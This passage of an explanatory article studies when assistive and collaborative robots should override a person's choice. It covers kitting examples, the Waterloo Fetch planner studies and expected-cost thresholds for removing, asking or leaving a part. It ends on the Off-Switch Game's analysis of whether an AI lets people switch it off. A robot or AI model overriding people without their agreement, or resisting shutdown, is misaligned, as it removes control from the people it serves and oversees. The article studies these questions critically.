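# When an assistive robot should override a human's choice

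## What counts as a robot overriding a person's choice?

A robot overrides a person when it undoes, blocks or replaces a step the person has chosen, without the person's agreement at that moment. The issue arises in human-robot collaboration, the study of people and robots that carry out one task together. In factories the robot is usually a collaborative robot, or cobot, which works in or near a person's workspace. In homes and care settings, related machines fetch objects, give reminders and help disabled people to eat or move about. These robots have to track the task and anticipate what the person will do next, so sooner or later they will detect a choice that does not fit their plan. Designers must decide in advance how the robot will respond, for example by keeping still, giving a warning or overriding the person.

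Suppose a worker and a collaborative robot are filling a tray with the parts for one water pump. Factories call this kitting, which means collecting all of a product's parts before assembly. The tray has numbered pockets, and an order sheet lists the part for each. The worker puts a rubber seal into pocket 3. The robot compares its camera image with the order and classifies the seal as unfit, and its arm can reach the pocket. Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues (2024) set up a similar task in *Human Leading or Following Preferences*, with coloured blocks for parts and a conveyor belt on which the robot sent misplaced blocks back to the person.

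### Wrong parts, faulty parts and slower choices

"Unfit" can mean several things here. The seal may be the wrong part, undamaged but in a pocket meant for something else. It may be a faulty part, cracked and so useless in any pocket. Or the seal may be sound and in the right pocket, and the mismatch is in how it got there. The worker may have walked to the far shelf for it, filled pocket 3 before pocket 2, or done a step that the robot's plan had assigned to the robot.

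A wrong part and a faulty part need different repairs. The wrong part can go back to the worker, who will need it elsewhere. A faulty part has to be taken out of use, and under the *competition specifications* of a robotic kitting contest, teams replace it with another of the same type. NIST's *Agility Challenges*, a set of tests for factory robots from the US standards institute, include an automatic check that tests for these faults separately. A tray passes only if no part is missing, faulty or upside down, and every part has the right type and colour. An upside-down part counts as wrong rather than faulty, since turning it over fixes it. The criteria don't include how long the tray took or the order in which the parts went in.

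This omission matters because whether a choice is an error depends on whose standard is used to judge it. The worker has accepted the goal on the order sheet, which is a tray from which somebody can build a pump that does not leak. A wrong or cracked seal defeats that goal, and a worker who noticed it would normally want it removed. The walk to the far shelf is an error only by the standard of least time, which the robot's planning software uses. The employer may well share that standard, but the worker never adopted it. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues told their participants that each misplaced block would cost the team a dollar and set them no time limit, so a slow route broke no rule that the participants had accepted.

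Whether a choice is an error depends on the person's goal. A slow plan can be an error for a worker who is racing to catch a delivery van, because that worker's goal includes time. A goal can also leave room for many good answers. In *When Should Robots Intervene?* (Hriscu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), 32 volunteers played nurses who prepared a patient's tray with a robot's help. The instructions fixed how many items to take from each category but not which ones, and no single combination was correct. If the robot had taken away a drink merely because its own plan contained a different one, it would have corrected no error. If the patient's dietary restrictions ruled out the drink, the case would look much more like the wrong part in the pump tray.

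All of this assumes that the robot has classified the seal correctly. A false alarm occurs when the robot judges a correct choice to be an error. Glare on the rubber can look like a crack, or the worker may know something that the robot has no record of, such as a substitution the supervisor approved ten minutes ago. The robot can act only on its classification, so it overrides the worker and spoils a good tray.

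### What the robot can do about it

The options below run roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Robot's action | At the tray | Override? | What the worker must do to keep the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The seal stays in pocket 3 | No | Nothing |
| Inform | A light or a voice flags pocket 3 | No | Ignore the signal |
| Ask | The robot offers to take the seal out and waits for an answer | No | Say no |
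| Rearrange the workspace | The robot slides the bin of suitable seals closer and the other bin further off | Usually not | Reach further |
| Block | The arm covers pocket 3 as the worker's hand approaches | Yes | Get the robot to move |
| Undo | The robot lifts the seal out | Yes | Put it back |
| Replace the plan | The robot puts in a part of its own choosing and reassigns the remaining pockets | Yes | Halt the robot and restore the old plan |

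Researchers have drawn up similar but shorter scales. In *Does It Affect You?* (2022), a tutoring robot could announce that a hint was available, give the hint unasked, or state the solution and select the answer on the student's laptop itself. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) sorts the initiatives of software assistants into three depths: preparing material without showing it, suggesting something for review, and executing without further confirmation. These scales suit tutoring and software, but a machine with an arm can also move bins and stand in the way, so the table has rows for both.

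Even feedback that only informs a person is hard to time well. *TanCRAFT* (2026), which concerns assembly tasks, explains that people try a piece in several positions before they commit to one, so their intention stays ambiguous, yet the feedback must come early enough to redirect the piece. A signal that comes too early interrupts a worker who was only testing a position.

The order in the table is also not fixed. A robot that asks about every pocket can bother a worker more than one that quietly moves a bin once. Hriscu and colleagues compared a robot that followed participants around and kept offering help with one that held back until the participant or the situation called for it. Neither robot took anything out of a participant's tray. On a five-point scale of intrusiveness, participants rated the insistent robot 2.88 on average and the selective one 1.91. A robot can therefore score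 badly on intrusion without overriding any choice.

It is unclear whether rearranging the workspace counts as an override. The robot acts before the worker has chosen and leaves every option available, so it isn't undoing a choice. But if it pulls a bin out of reach as the worker goes to grab it, it has blocked a choice.

Blocking is also open to the objection that it physically constrains the person. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed the literature on robots in health care, education and private homes, checked their list of values with two focus groups of technology ethics experts, and used the result to build a web tool, the HRI Value Compass. The tool's *Agency* page states that a robot should never physically constrain or force its user. It also reports that people in a study of care robots rejected physical restraint outright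 but accepted repeated reminders. By that standard, putting the arm across pocket 3 may be worse than removing the seal, because removal leaves the worker's hands free, even though it undoes more of the worker's effort.

How bad an override is depends largely on whether the worker can reverse it. If the robot sets the seal down beside the tray, the worker can put it back in two seconds, but if the robot drops it into a scrap chute, the worker can't get it back. Even a possible reversal can be awkward. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues deliberately made it less straightforward for participants to reject a task the robot had assigned them, by requiring them to mark the task as done on a tablet and then mark the block as returned. Reversibility reduces the harm of an override, especially one caused by a false alarm. A reversible override is still an override, though, because the robot has undone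 a step the worker chose without the worker's agreement.

Advance notice can affect whether an action counts as an override. *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (Formosa, 2021) distinguishes three designs by the person's role in the decision. With a human in the loop, the robot offers options and acts only after the person picks one. With a human on the loop, the robot offers options but acts on its own if the person does not respond. With a human out of the loop, the person has no say. A robot that asks about the seal and waits has the worker in the loop, and if the worker nods, removing the seal is not an override. A robot that announces "removing this in five seconds" has the worker on the loop. If the worker objects and the robot stops, it has not overridden anything. If the worker says nothing, perhaps because the factory is loud, the robot goes ahead without agreement, and the removal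 counts as an override with notice. Permission given long before does not count as agreement either. A worker who agreed on Monday that the robot may remove cracked seals has not agreed to this removal on Thursday. The standing permission is relevant to whether the override is justified, and therefore to the charge of paternalism (interference with a person's choice, against their will, for their own good), but whether the removal is an override depends only on what happens at the moment of the act.

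### Refusals, emergency stops and requested help

A robot that refuses a command withholds its own action but does not interfere with the person's. If the worker tells the robot to fetch a seal from bin 4 and it does not go, the worker can still get one. The action list that Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues wrote for their robot makes this distinction, with separate entries for returning a wrong block from the shared table and rejecting a task that the human assigned.

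Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, also distinguishes rejecting a single command from disobeying for the sake of the plan behind it. A guide robot might be able to take the next turn safely but predict that the route leads to a crossing its handler cannot manage. It could then propose another route, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the command. Mirsky's real-world model is the guide dog, which refuses to step forward when a car is coming and at other times pulls its handler away from an obstacle. Mirsky describes the refusal as overriding a command too, but under the narrower definition above, only the pull is plainly an override, because the dog replaces the path the handler had chosen.

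The distinction between refusing and blocking weakens when a person cannot act without the machine. Someone who cannot lift a spoon and eats with a robotic arm has no other way to take the next bite, so the arm's refusal to bring it has the effect of a block. A factory worker can almost always get around a robot's refusal, but a person who needs physical assistance may have no way to do so.

An emergency stop halts a machine to prevent injury, not to correct a person's choice of seal for pocket 3. In the block experiment, the researcher was ready to press an emergency stop or steer the robot by joystick. Either action would have interrupted the robot without changing the participant's choices. A cobot that freezes when a hand enters its path does the same automatically.

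Requested help can look like an override to someone who didn't hear the request. If the worker says "take that one out for me" and the robot's arm lifts the seal out, the robot is carrying out the worker's choice. Unrequested help isn't necessarily an override either. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) compares a robot that offers clarification or encouragement when it infers confusion or frustration with one that helps only on request, apart from basic guidance and periodic check-ins. The first robot takes more initiative, but an offer the person can decline doesn't override their choice.

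### Trust, autonomy, control and time

Trust is the person's expectation that the robot will perform well and in their interest. It is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do. According to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), people with too little trust leave a capable system unused, and people with too much rely on one that may fail. At the tray, a worker with too little trust rechecks every pocket the robot fills, while a worker with too much lets the robot throw away sound seals. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) notes that researchers do not agree on a definition of trust, and almost 30% of the articles reviewed in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) offer none. Two experiments that both report "trust" may therefore have measured different things.

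Personal autonomy is a person's ability to decide and act on their own reasons. Philosophers dispute the details, but Formosa finds that most theories require competence, such as the capacity to reflect on one's values, and authenticity, meaning that the values are one's own and not the product of manipulation or coercion. Robot autonomy is how much the robot decides and does without human input. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* reports that researchers who define it precisely have mostly used a single scale of human involvement. Formosa argues that more robot autonomy does not always mean less personal autonomy. A cobot that fetches the heavy pump housings unprompted has gained robot autonomy, but the worker may have lost nothing of value and now has more attention for the choices that need judgement. If the cobot starts to reverse the worker's choices, however, its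 added autonomy does reduce the worker's.

Sense of control, which many papers call sense of agency, is the feeling of causing and steering what happens. (The HRI Value Compass uses "agency" for actual physical freedom.) How much control people feel can differ from how much they have. For example, a worker whose hand goes to the bin that the robot slid closer may feel fully in control of a choice the robot arranged. In a systematic review, Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) found 22 empirical studies of human autonomy or sense of agency around robots, but little work that connected the two. They leave open whether people must feel that they cause their actions before they can experience those actions as in line with their values.

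Task time, finally, runs from the first part to a tray that passes inspection, rework included.

These quantities conflict even in the simplest case. Suppose the seal is cracked. If the robot removes it at once, the tray is delayed by a few seconds and nobody has to open a leaking pump next week. But the worker turns round to find an empty pocket and feels less in control. The worker's trust in the robot could rise or fall, depending largely on whether the worker can see the crack. If the robot asks first, the worker keeps the decision, but the work pauses for every suspect part. If it does nothing, the worker feels entirely in control, but the tray will fail to do the one thing the worker wanted from it. An override looks harder to justify when the seal is sound but comes from the far shelf, because it could save time at most and would correct no error.

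A robot can also lose a person's trust when it is right. Oh and colleagues gave 30 people scenarios involving software assistants and found that trust fell sharply after an assistant intervened more or less deeply than the person preferred just once, even though its work was correct. Returning to the preferred depth did not always restore trust. The scenarios were imagined and involved software, so the size of the effect may differ for a robot arm, but the worker who finds pocket 3 empty is in a similar position.

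The hospital-tray study shows a trade-off of this kind with a physical robot, though it involved no overrides. Participants worked faster with the insistent robot, which they found more intrusive, averaging 303 seconds per session against 342 with the selective one. Their ratings of how dominant they felt, the study's closest measure of a sense of control, barely differed. Fourteen participants preferred the insistent robot, 15 preferred the selective one, and three had no clear preference. Those who preferred the selective robot mentioned autonomy and less pressure, while those who preferred the insistent one agreed that it intruded more but valued the company in an unfamiliar place.

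## How does a planning robot decide to take back a wrong part?

The block experiment is one of a series of studies at the University of Waterloo in Canada, where Ali Noormohammadi-Asl, Stephen Smith, Kerstin Dautenhahn and several co-authors built a planner for a robot that shares a task with one person. The robot decides whether to lead or follow by continually estimating how much the person wants to lead and how often the person makes mistakes. It lets the person lead as long as this does not hurt the team's performance too much. The planner treats a misplaced block as unfinished work and schedules its removal like any other step, so the decision to take it back does not depend on either estimate.

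### Why the robot tries to balance preference and performance

The group began with an online experiment, reported in *The Effect of Robot Decision Making on Human Perception of a Robot* (Noormohammadi, Dahiya and colleagues, 2021), in which participants organised a set of objects with a simulated robot. The robot put the person's preferences first, put its own goals first (which stood for the team's performance), or balanced the two. The balanced strategy kept the team's performance high, and the group found no sign that it made people think worse of the robot or the collaboration.

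The ratings of the balanced robot and of the robot that favoured the person did not differ significantly, but this result from one remote study does not show that people have no objection to giving up some control. Noormohammadi-Asl names another limitation in *Preference and Performance-Based Adaptive Task Planning in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a thesis that covers the whole series. The experimenters assigned the strategies at random, and the robot kept to its strategy whatever the participant preferred and however well the participant worked, so someone who wanted instructions could have been given the robot that deferred. The later planner therefore had to estimate its partner's preferences and performance.

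### How the robot estimates preference and error

*Task Selection and Planning in Human-Robot Collaborative Processes* (Noormohammadi-Asl, Ayub and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and a test of it in simulation. A person and a robot fill 20 numbered boxes, five in each of four workspaces, with objects of the right colours. Either can choose the next object, or tell the other to place an object by putting it on the other's tray.

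The robot cannot observe a preference directly, so it keeps a probability for each possible value. The person's preference to follow, *f*, can take six values from 0 (the person very likely wants to lead) to 1 (the person very likely wants to follow). The robot starts with most of its belief near 0.8, so it expects to lead. The chance that the person makes a mistake, *e*, can take eleven values from 0 to 1, and the robot starts near 0.2, so it expects a fairly accurate partner. After each of the person's actions, the robot updates both beliefs with Bayes' rule, raising the probability of the values that make the action likely and lowering the others.

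The evidence about *f* comes from the person's last three actions. The robot counts how often they assigned it a step, how often they took an object that it had put on their tray, and how often they left such an object there. It gives extra weight to assigned steps. The printed formula groups assigning a step with accepting one, although assigning suggests leading and accepting suggests following. This looks like a misprint, because the robot's estimates in the simulation moved close to the values that the researchers had given the simulated person.

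The rule for *e* is simpler. A wrong action shifts the robot's belief towards the next higher error rate, and a correct action shifts it towards the next lower one. Correct actions count only if the robot did not assign them. This makes sense because placing a block the robot has just handed over shows obedience and gives no evidence about the person's memory.

### How the robot allocates and schedules the steps

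The planner then allocates the remaining steps. Each allocation has a cost, and the two cost terms, with the symbols renamed here for readability, are:

- Person does the step, on the robot's instruction: (person's time × *f*) + *L* × (1 − *f*)
- Robot does the step: robot's time + *M* × *e* + *D*

*L* is a penalty for instructing someone who would rather lead. *M* is a penalty for not instructing someone who makes mistakes, since that person will then choose the next object alone and may choose badly. *D* applies only when the robot has already put the object for that step on the person's tray, and it discourages the robot from reversing that decision.

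Suppose a step takes the person 10 seconds and the robot 16, with *L* at 30, *M* at 20 and *D* at 0. For a person who likes to follow (*f* = 0.8), an instruction has a cost of 8 + 6 = 14. That is less than the robot's own 16 seconds before any penalty, so the robot gives the instruction. For a person who likes to lead (*f* = 0.2), the cost of an instruction is 2 + 24 = 26. If this person is accurate (*e* = 0.1), the cost of the robot doing the step itself is only 18, so it gives no instruction. That cost rises as the person makes more mistakes. Once *e* exceeds 0.5, it passes 26, and the robot gives instructions even though the person doesn't want them. A larger *L* would raise this threshold, so the designer's choice of penalties determines how much weight a preference to lead receives.

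This step-by-step comparison simplifies the real calculation, in which the planner minimises the larger of the two partners' total costs. A separate calculation then orders the steps so that the whole job finishes as early as possible, while following the numbering of the boxes and never giving anyone two steps at once. The researchers split the problem this way because solving allocation and timing together takes too long for a robot that must replan during the work. If an allocation has no workable schedule, the planner finds another.

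The job ends only when every box holds the correct object, so the robot must remove any wrong object, and the planner can choose only when. The planner's terms therefore include no comparison between removing a wrong object and leaving it in place. A general comparison would need a penalty for leaving an error uncorrected, which this planner doesn't have.

### What adaptation gained in simulation

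Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues tested the planner on simulated people with different habits, running it ten times for each combination. They also ran a version that accounted only for completion time and treated every person as an accurate follower. The results below are averages for a simulated person who mostly prefers to lead.

| Person's chance of choosing a wrong object | Version of the planner | Person's wrong actions | Steps assigned by the robot | Robot's total time (s) |
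|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Time only | 1.4 | 9.3 | 140.8 |
| 0.1 | Adaptive | 0.9 | 6.3 | 149.2 |
| 0.4 | Time only | 5.0 | 10.4 | 149.3 |
| 0.4 | Adaptive | 3.1 | 8.5 | 160.5 |
| 0.8 | Time only | 11.4 | 11.7 | 200.1 |
| 0.8 | Adaptive | 8.5 | 10.1 | 172.1 |

The adaptive robot gave fewer instructions and still had fewer mistakes to correct. The researchers explain that the other version did not give the right instructions at the right moments. They conclude that adaptation significantly improved the team's performance. It reduced mistakes at every level of human accuracy, but shortened the job only with the least accurate person. With the other two, deferring to the person's preference to lead made the job 8 to 11 seconds longer.

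Simulated people with poor memory made fewer mistakes when they were more willing to follow the robot. When the chance of choosing a wrong object was 0.8, a person who nearly always followed made 1.9 wrong actions on average, compared with 8.5 for one who mostly led. A robot that leads early may therefore have fewer wrong parts to remove later. These results depend on a very simple model of a person, who never gets annoyed or stops cooperating.

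In *Adapting to Human Preferences to Lead or Follow in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Noormohammadi-Asl, Ayub and colleagues (2023) next put the planner on a real robot, Fetch, which is mobile and has an arm. One of the experimenters acted out different partners, including accurate and inaccurate leaders, accurate and inaccurate followers, and a leader who began well and then forgot the pattern. The robot adjusted its role appropriately to each. This shows that the software worked on a physical machine, but not how other people would respond to it, because the experimenter already knew the planner.

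### What each side is allowed to do

In the experiment with participants, Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues gave the person and the robot six actions each. Both announced their actions on the same tablet.

| The person can | The robot can |
|---|---|
| Choose a step for themselves | Choose a step for itself |
| Assign a step to the robot | Assign a step to the person |
| Return a block from the shared table | Return a *wrong* block from the shared table |
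| Carry out a step the robot assigned | Carry out a *correct* step the person assigned |
| Cancel a step assigned to the robot | Cancel a step assigned to the person |
| Reject a step the robot assigned | Reject a step the person assigned |

The researchers describe the two lists as giving the person and the robot equivalent agency. As written, the lists give the person slightly more freedom, because the words "wrong" and "correct" restrict only the robot. But those restrictions make sense only if the robot knows which blocks are wrong. When a participant used that freedom to take a correct block off the table, the researchers counted it as a wrong action.

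The lists also make refusing harder for the person than for the robot. In the 2023 version, the robot could reject the person's assignments, but the person couldn't reject the robot's. The later version let the person do so through a deliberately awkward pair of entries on the tablet. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues say they wanted to give the robot more room to adjust its leading role, or to resume it when the person performed badly.

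The awkward button makes the results harder to interpret. A participant who accepts an instruction may agree with it, or may find it easier to carry out than to reject. If the robot then treats acceptance as a sign that the person likes to follow, as the simulated version did, it could overestimate the person's willingness and give still more instructions. A fair test would make accepting and rejecting equally easy.

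The robot has no action for warning the person that a block looks wrong or for asking whether to remove it, though both were options in the earlier pump-tray example. The person can cancel a step they gave the robot, but has no action for cancelling a removal the robot has chosen, even though the tablet notifies them of it.

### One wrong block, from placement to return

For example, a participant might be filling the second of the four workspaces, where spot 3 should hold a blue block. The participant memorised the pattern a few minutes ago and now has only a hint sheet, which shows spot 3 as either blue or green. Green seems right to the participant, and the green blocks are close by, while the blue ones are on the far table. The participant uses the tablet to select the step and scan the marker on a green block, then puts the block in spot 3.

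The scan shows the robot which block is now in the spot. The robot compares the block with the full pattern in its memory, finds that the colours do not match, and records a wrong action. It then marks spot 3 as unfilled again and adds removing the green block to its list of work. It also raises its estimate of the participant's error rate, which makes it more likely to give instructions from here on.

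The robot then replans. It must remove the wrong part, but it doesn't have to do so immediately. In an example plan from the simulation paper, the person makes three mistakes, two of them in the same workspace, before the robot repairs any. The robot plans to refill one of the three spots itself and gives the other two back to the person, specifying the correct object for each. A participant who gets spot 3 back in this way loses both a block and the choice of what replaces it.

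When the removal comes up in the schedule, Fetch drives to the shared table. A red lamp lights up to keep the participant away while the arm is moving, but the participant can keep planning or fetch blocks from the other tables. The robot lifts out the green block and puts it on the conveyor belt, which keeps the arm and the person apart, so the robot never has to hand anything over directly. Spot 3 then stays empty until the partner assigned in the new plan places a blue block there.

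This is a mild override, since the green block comes back undamaged and can go wherever the pattern needs green. The belt would work equally well for the wrong seal in the pump tray, but it would return a cracked seal to the worker because the planner has no category for faulty parts.

The robot treats a slow choice differently from a wrong one. If the participant had placed the correct blue block after a needlessly long walk, the robot would have left it there. In the group's general description of the framework, a person who plans inefficiently can lose the lead, but the robot removes only blocks of the wrong colour. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues write that they judged participants' choices by block colour because anyone can understand that measure. They expected that travel distance or completion time would be harder to judge and could lead to conflicts with the robot.

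### What happened with 48 participants

The group recruited 58 people at the university and analysed data from 48, excluding ten for reasons that included a software bug and a robot malfunction. Their average age was 24, and all but four were students. Each participant had 45 seconds to memorise a colour pattern for the 20 spots, then swapped it for a hint sheet on which between 6 and 12 of the spots showed two possible colours. Participants did one practice pattern without the robot and then three with Fetch, for a total of 144 collaborative tasks. Fetch waited at the start of each task until the participant had chosen a step, so that anyone who wanted to lead could begin by giving it work.

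The researchers falsely told participants that misplaced blocks carried a dollar penalty and that the robot might occasionally make a wrong decision. The participants learned of the deception afterwards and received a 30-dollar gift card.

Every collaborative task ended with all the blocks in the right places because the robot repaired the participants' mistakes. In the solo task, 28 of the 48 participants made at least one mistake. With the robot, 12 did so on the hardest pattern, and 9 and 3 on the other two, for a total of 24 of the 144 collaborative tasks. Those mistakes include assigning the robot a wrong block or taking back a correct one, so the robot may have removed a placed block in even fewer tasks. The study is therefore much better evidence about working with an adaptive robot than about having a robot undo one's work.

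Participants' trust in the robot rose over the session. They rated how predictable and dependable it was, how well it would cope in future and how much they trusted it overall, once after watching a video of Fetch and again after each collaborative task. Ratings were higher after the tasks than after the video, and higher after the third task than after the first. Participants also became more confident of completing the task, and expected more help from the robot each time. The manuscript, which still shows its revision marks, gives the same test result (H = 13.85, p = .003) for the trust ratings and for self-confidence. Two different questionnaires are unlikely to produce this, so one of the figures is probably a copying error. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues note that *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* published the article in January 2025, and the published version is the one to use for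 that number.

Participants were warned about the robot's mistakes before they gave their first trust rating, and then worked with a robot whose decisions were always right. Their trust may have risen partly because they found that the warning was exaggerated. People who had been told that the robot was reliable might have started with more trust and gained less.

On a standard workload questionnaire, participants reported less mental demand, effort and frustration when working with the robot than when working alone, and felt more successful. They also felt less rushed in the second and third collaborative tasks than in the solo one, although no task had a time limit. Physical demand did not change significantly, probably because the participants were faster than Fetch and still placed most of the blocks. One participant said of the robot, "Mentally, it can compensate for me, but physically,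 I can compensate for it."

Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues attribute the lower workload to the collaboration, but practice could also explain it. Everyone did the solo task first, with the same pattern, so they had practised by the later tasks. The researchers recognised this problem for self-confidence and pointed to the rising expectation of help as a sign that practice was not the only cause. That argument is reasonable, but it cannot separate the effect of practice from that of collaboration. To do that, the study would have needed half the participants to do the solo task last.

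### Who wanted to lead

Afterwards the researchers showed each participant a video of their own session and asked whether they preferred to assign steps or be assigned them. Seventeen wanted to lead, 20 wanted to collaborate but slightly preferred to lead, seven leaned towards following, and four fitted none of these groups. So 37 of the 48 leaned towards leading, even though their trust in the robot was growing.

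Participants assigned fewer blocks to the robot, Fetch, in the last task than in the first. In interviews, they said that the robot was slow and that they preferred to handle more of the blocks themselves. Some added that they would give it more if the job were longer or the blocks were farther apart. For many of them, leading seems to have meant controlling their own steps more than directing the robot's.

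The preference also weakened when the task got harder. On the pattern with 12 uncertain spots, participants chose fewer steps for themselves and did more of what the robot assigned. The researchers think that people relied on the robot when their own memory failed, and that the planner detected this need. But the planner could have caused part of the shift regardless of what participants wanted, because it gives more instructions to people who make more mistakes.

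Surprisingly, participants who scored higher for an authoritarian leadership style on a questionnaire, which means keeping firm control over one's followers, trusted the robot more at the start and accepted more steps from it. This correlation is tentative because the study had only 48 participants, nearly all of them students at one university. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues call for further study with a more diverse group.

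*To Lead or to Follow?* (2024), a companion paper on the project's planner, reports that the framework met its aims of improving team performance, respecting people's preferences and giving them a positive view of the robot.

### What participants thought of being corrected

The questionnaires did not measure how participants felt when the robot took a block away. The closest evidence is the general ratings they gave after each task. On average, they agreed that Fetch was intelligent and committed, that its decisions were reliable, and that they had collaborated well with it, and they did not think it slowed the team down much. Frustration did not differ between the three collaborative patterns (p = .87), although four times as many people made mistakes on the hardest pattern as on the easiest. If each removal had irritated people a great deal, some difference might have appeared. But so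 few people were corrected that even strong irritation among them might not show up in an average over all 48 participants.

The participants also had good reasons to accept correction. They believed that each wrong block would cost them a dollar, they had a clear standard for what counted as wrong, and many knew that they had half forgotten the pattern. An experienced worker who is sure that a seal is the right one has less reason to accept a robot's decision to remove it.

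Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed an infallible robot. Fetch had the correct pattern in memory, and participants identified each block for it by scanning a marker, so it could hardly mistake a correct block for a wrong one. In a factory, either the robot or the worker could be working from wrong information, and the researchers leave this kind of conflict to future work. If the order sheet in the robot's memory were out of date, their planner would have the robot remove a correct part and count it as the worker's mistake. If the worker put the part back, the planner would count another mistake. It would raise its estimate of the worker's error rate, and the robot would take more of the lead and give more instructions, even though the worker was right.

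The study also had no condition in which Fetch saw a wrong block and left it alone, or pointed it out and let the participant fix it. Participants worked without correction only in the solo practice task, when the robot was also absent, mistakes carried no penalty and everyone was new to the job. They finished every shared tray correctly with a robot that removed their mistakes, but they might have done the same with only a warning, such as a red light over spot 3. The 48-person study had no group with a fixed leader either, so the comparison of strategies still depends on the online experiment and the simulation.

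## When does taking the part away cost less than leaving it or asking?

In the Waterloo experiments, the robot knew the correct pattern, so every block it removed was wrong. A robot that judges a rubber seal from a camera image can only estimate the probability that the seal is faulty, so it may remove a sound one. Removing the seal also takes time, and the worker may dislike losing it. Comparing expected costs can account for all of this and show how sure the robot must be before an override has the lowest expected cost.

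### Undoing compared with leaving

Let *p* be the probability that the part is wrong, which here includes faulty parts. Four costs matter, all in seconds of working time:

- *L*: the cost of leaving an error in the tray (unrelated to the *L* in the Waterloo planner)
- *c*: the cost of undoing the step
- *w*: the extra cost if the step was correct, because somebody must do it again
- *k*: the value the person puts on not being overridden

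If the robot leaves the part, the expected cost is *pL*. If it undoes the step, it incurs *c* and *k* every time, and *w* only when the part was right. Undoing is therefore cheaper when

*pL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*w* + *k*, or equivalently *p* > (*c* + *w* + *k*) / (*L* + *w*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wrong seal leads to 120 seconds of rework, removing a seal takes 15 seconds, and redoing a correct step takes another 40. If the worker doesn't mind being overridden (*k* = 0), the threshold is 55/160, or 0.34. A robot that is 40% sure the seal is wrong should then remove it, although it will be wrong more often than right. If the worker would give up 30 seconds to avoid an override (*k* = 30), the threshold rises to 85/160, or 0.53.

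This kind of threshold comes from office software. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. He assigned values to acting and to doing nothing, both when the user wants help and when the user doesn't. The program should act once the probability exceeds the threshold at which acting and doing nothing have equal expected value. The threshold is higher when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and lower when the user is rushed, because the user then loses more if help doesn't come.

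### Adding a question

Horvitz's program could also ask the user. Suppose a question at the tray takes 8 seconds, including the interruption. Suppose also that the worker answers correctly 90% of the time, whether the part is right or wrong, and that the robot follows the answer.

If the part is wrong, a correct answer leads to a removal (15 seconds) and an incorrect one leaves the error in place (120 seconds), for an average of 25.5 seconds. If the part is right, a correct answer adds no time and an incorrect one adds 55 seconds, for an average of 5.5 seconds. The expected time lost by asking is therefore 8 + 25.5*p* + 5.5(1 − *p*), or 13.5 + 20*p*, seconds. This does not include *k*, because a removal that the worker has agreed to is not an override.

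| *p* | Leave | Ask | Undo, *k* = 0 | Undo, *k* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 15.5 | 51 | 81 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 19.5 | 43 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 23.5 | 35 | 65 |
| 0.7 | 84 | 27.5 | 27 | 57 |
| 0.9 | 108 | 31.5 | 19 | 49 |

Asking is better than leaving the part in place when *p* is above 0.135. When *k* = 0, taking the part away is better than asking only if *p* is above 0.69, and when *k* = 30 it is never better. Skipping the question saves only 18.5 seconds even when the robot is certain, so the robot should always ask before taking a part from a worker who values control at more than that. If it couldn't ask, it would take the seal from the worker with *k* = 30 once *p* reached 0.53. Much of the apparent case for overriding people therefore comes from leaving out the option to ask.

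With *k* = 0, asking never costs the least if the worker answers correctly less than about 61% of the time. Asking is also useless if the worker can't hear the question or if the tray will be sealed before they answer, and in those cases the first threshold applies again.

The time needed to redo a step differs greatly between people. Someone who controls a robotic arm with a joystick might need four minutes for a step that takes a factory worker 40 seconds. With *w* = 240 and everything else unchanged, undoing is better than asking only above *p* = 0.92, even when *k* = 0. A robot using a threshold tuned on a factory floor would therefore undo this person's work far too often.

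### Why the same alarm can justify different actions

The robot's detector does not give *p* directly. Suppose it flags 95% of faulty parts (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of sound ones (its specificity). The probability that a flagged part is faulty also depends on how common faulty parts are, so it is not necessarily 95%.

If 5% of 2,000 parts are faulty, the detector flags 95 of the 100 faulty parts and 95 of the 1,900 sound ones, so *p* after an alarm is 0.5. With the costs above, the robot should then ask. If 20% are faulty, the detector flags 380 of the 400 faulty parts and 80 of the 1,600 sound ones, so *p* is about 0.83, and the robot should remove the part if *k* is below about 8 seconds and ask otherwise. If 0.5% are faulty, *p* is about 0.09, and the robot should leave the part alone.

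The relevant base rate is the share of faulty parts among those the worker has decided to use, which can be much lower than the share in the bin. Suppose 20% of the seals in the bin are cracked, and the worker notices and discards four out of five cracked ones. Fewer than 5% of the seals that reach the tray are then cracked, so *p* after an alarm falls from 0.83 to just under 0.5. (This assumes that the worker discards no sound seals and that the camera is equally good at spotting the cracks the worker missed.) A robot that used the bin's fault rate would ignore the worker's inspection and override an expert as readily as a novice.

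### Obeying a person who makes mistakes

So far the worker's reliability has been a fixed number. Two papers from the University of California, Berkeley, examine more generally when a robot should defer to a person who knows what they want but may choose badly.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an AI system would let people switch it off. In its model, a robot considers one action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to benefit the person, but only the person knows how much the action is worth to them.

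If the person is rational, they allow the action exactly when it benefits them, so waiting for their decision is never worse for the robot than its other options. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the person's decision gives the robot information it lacks.

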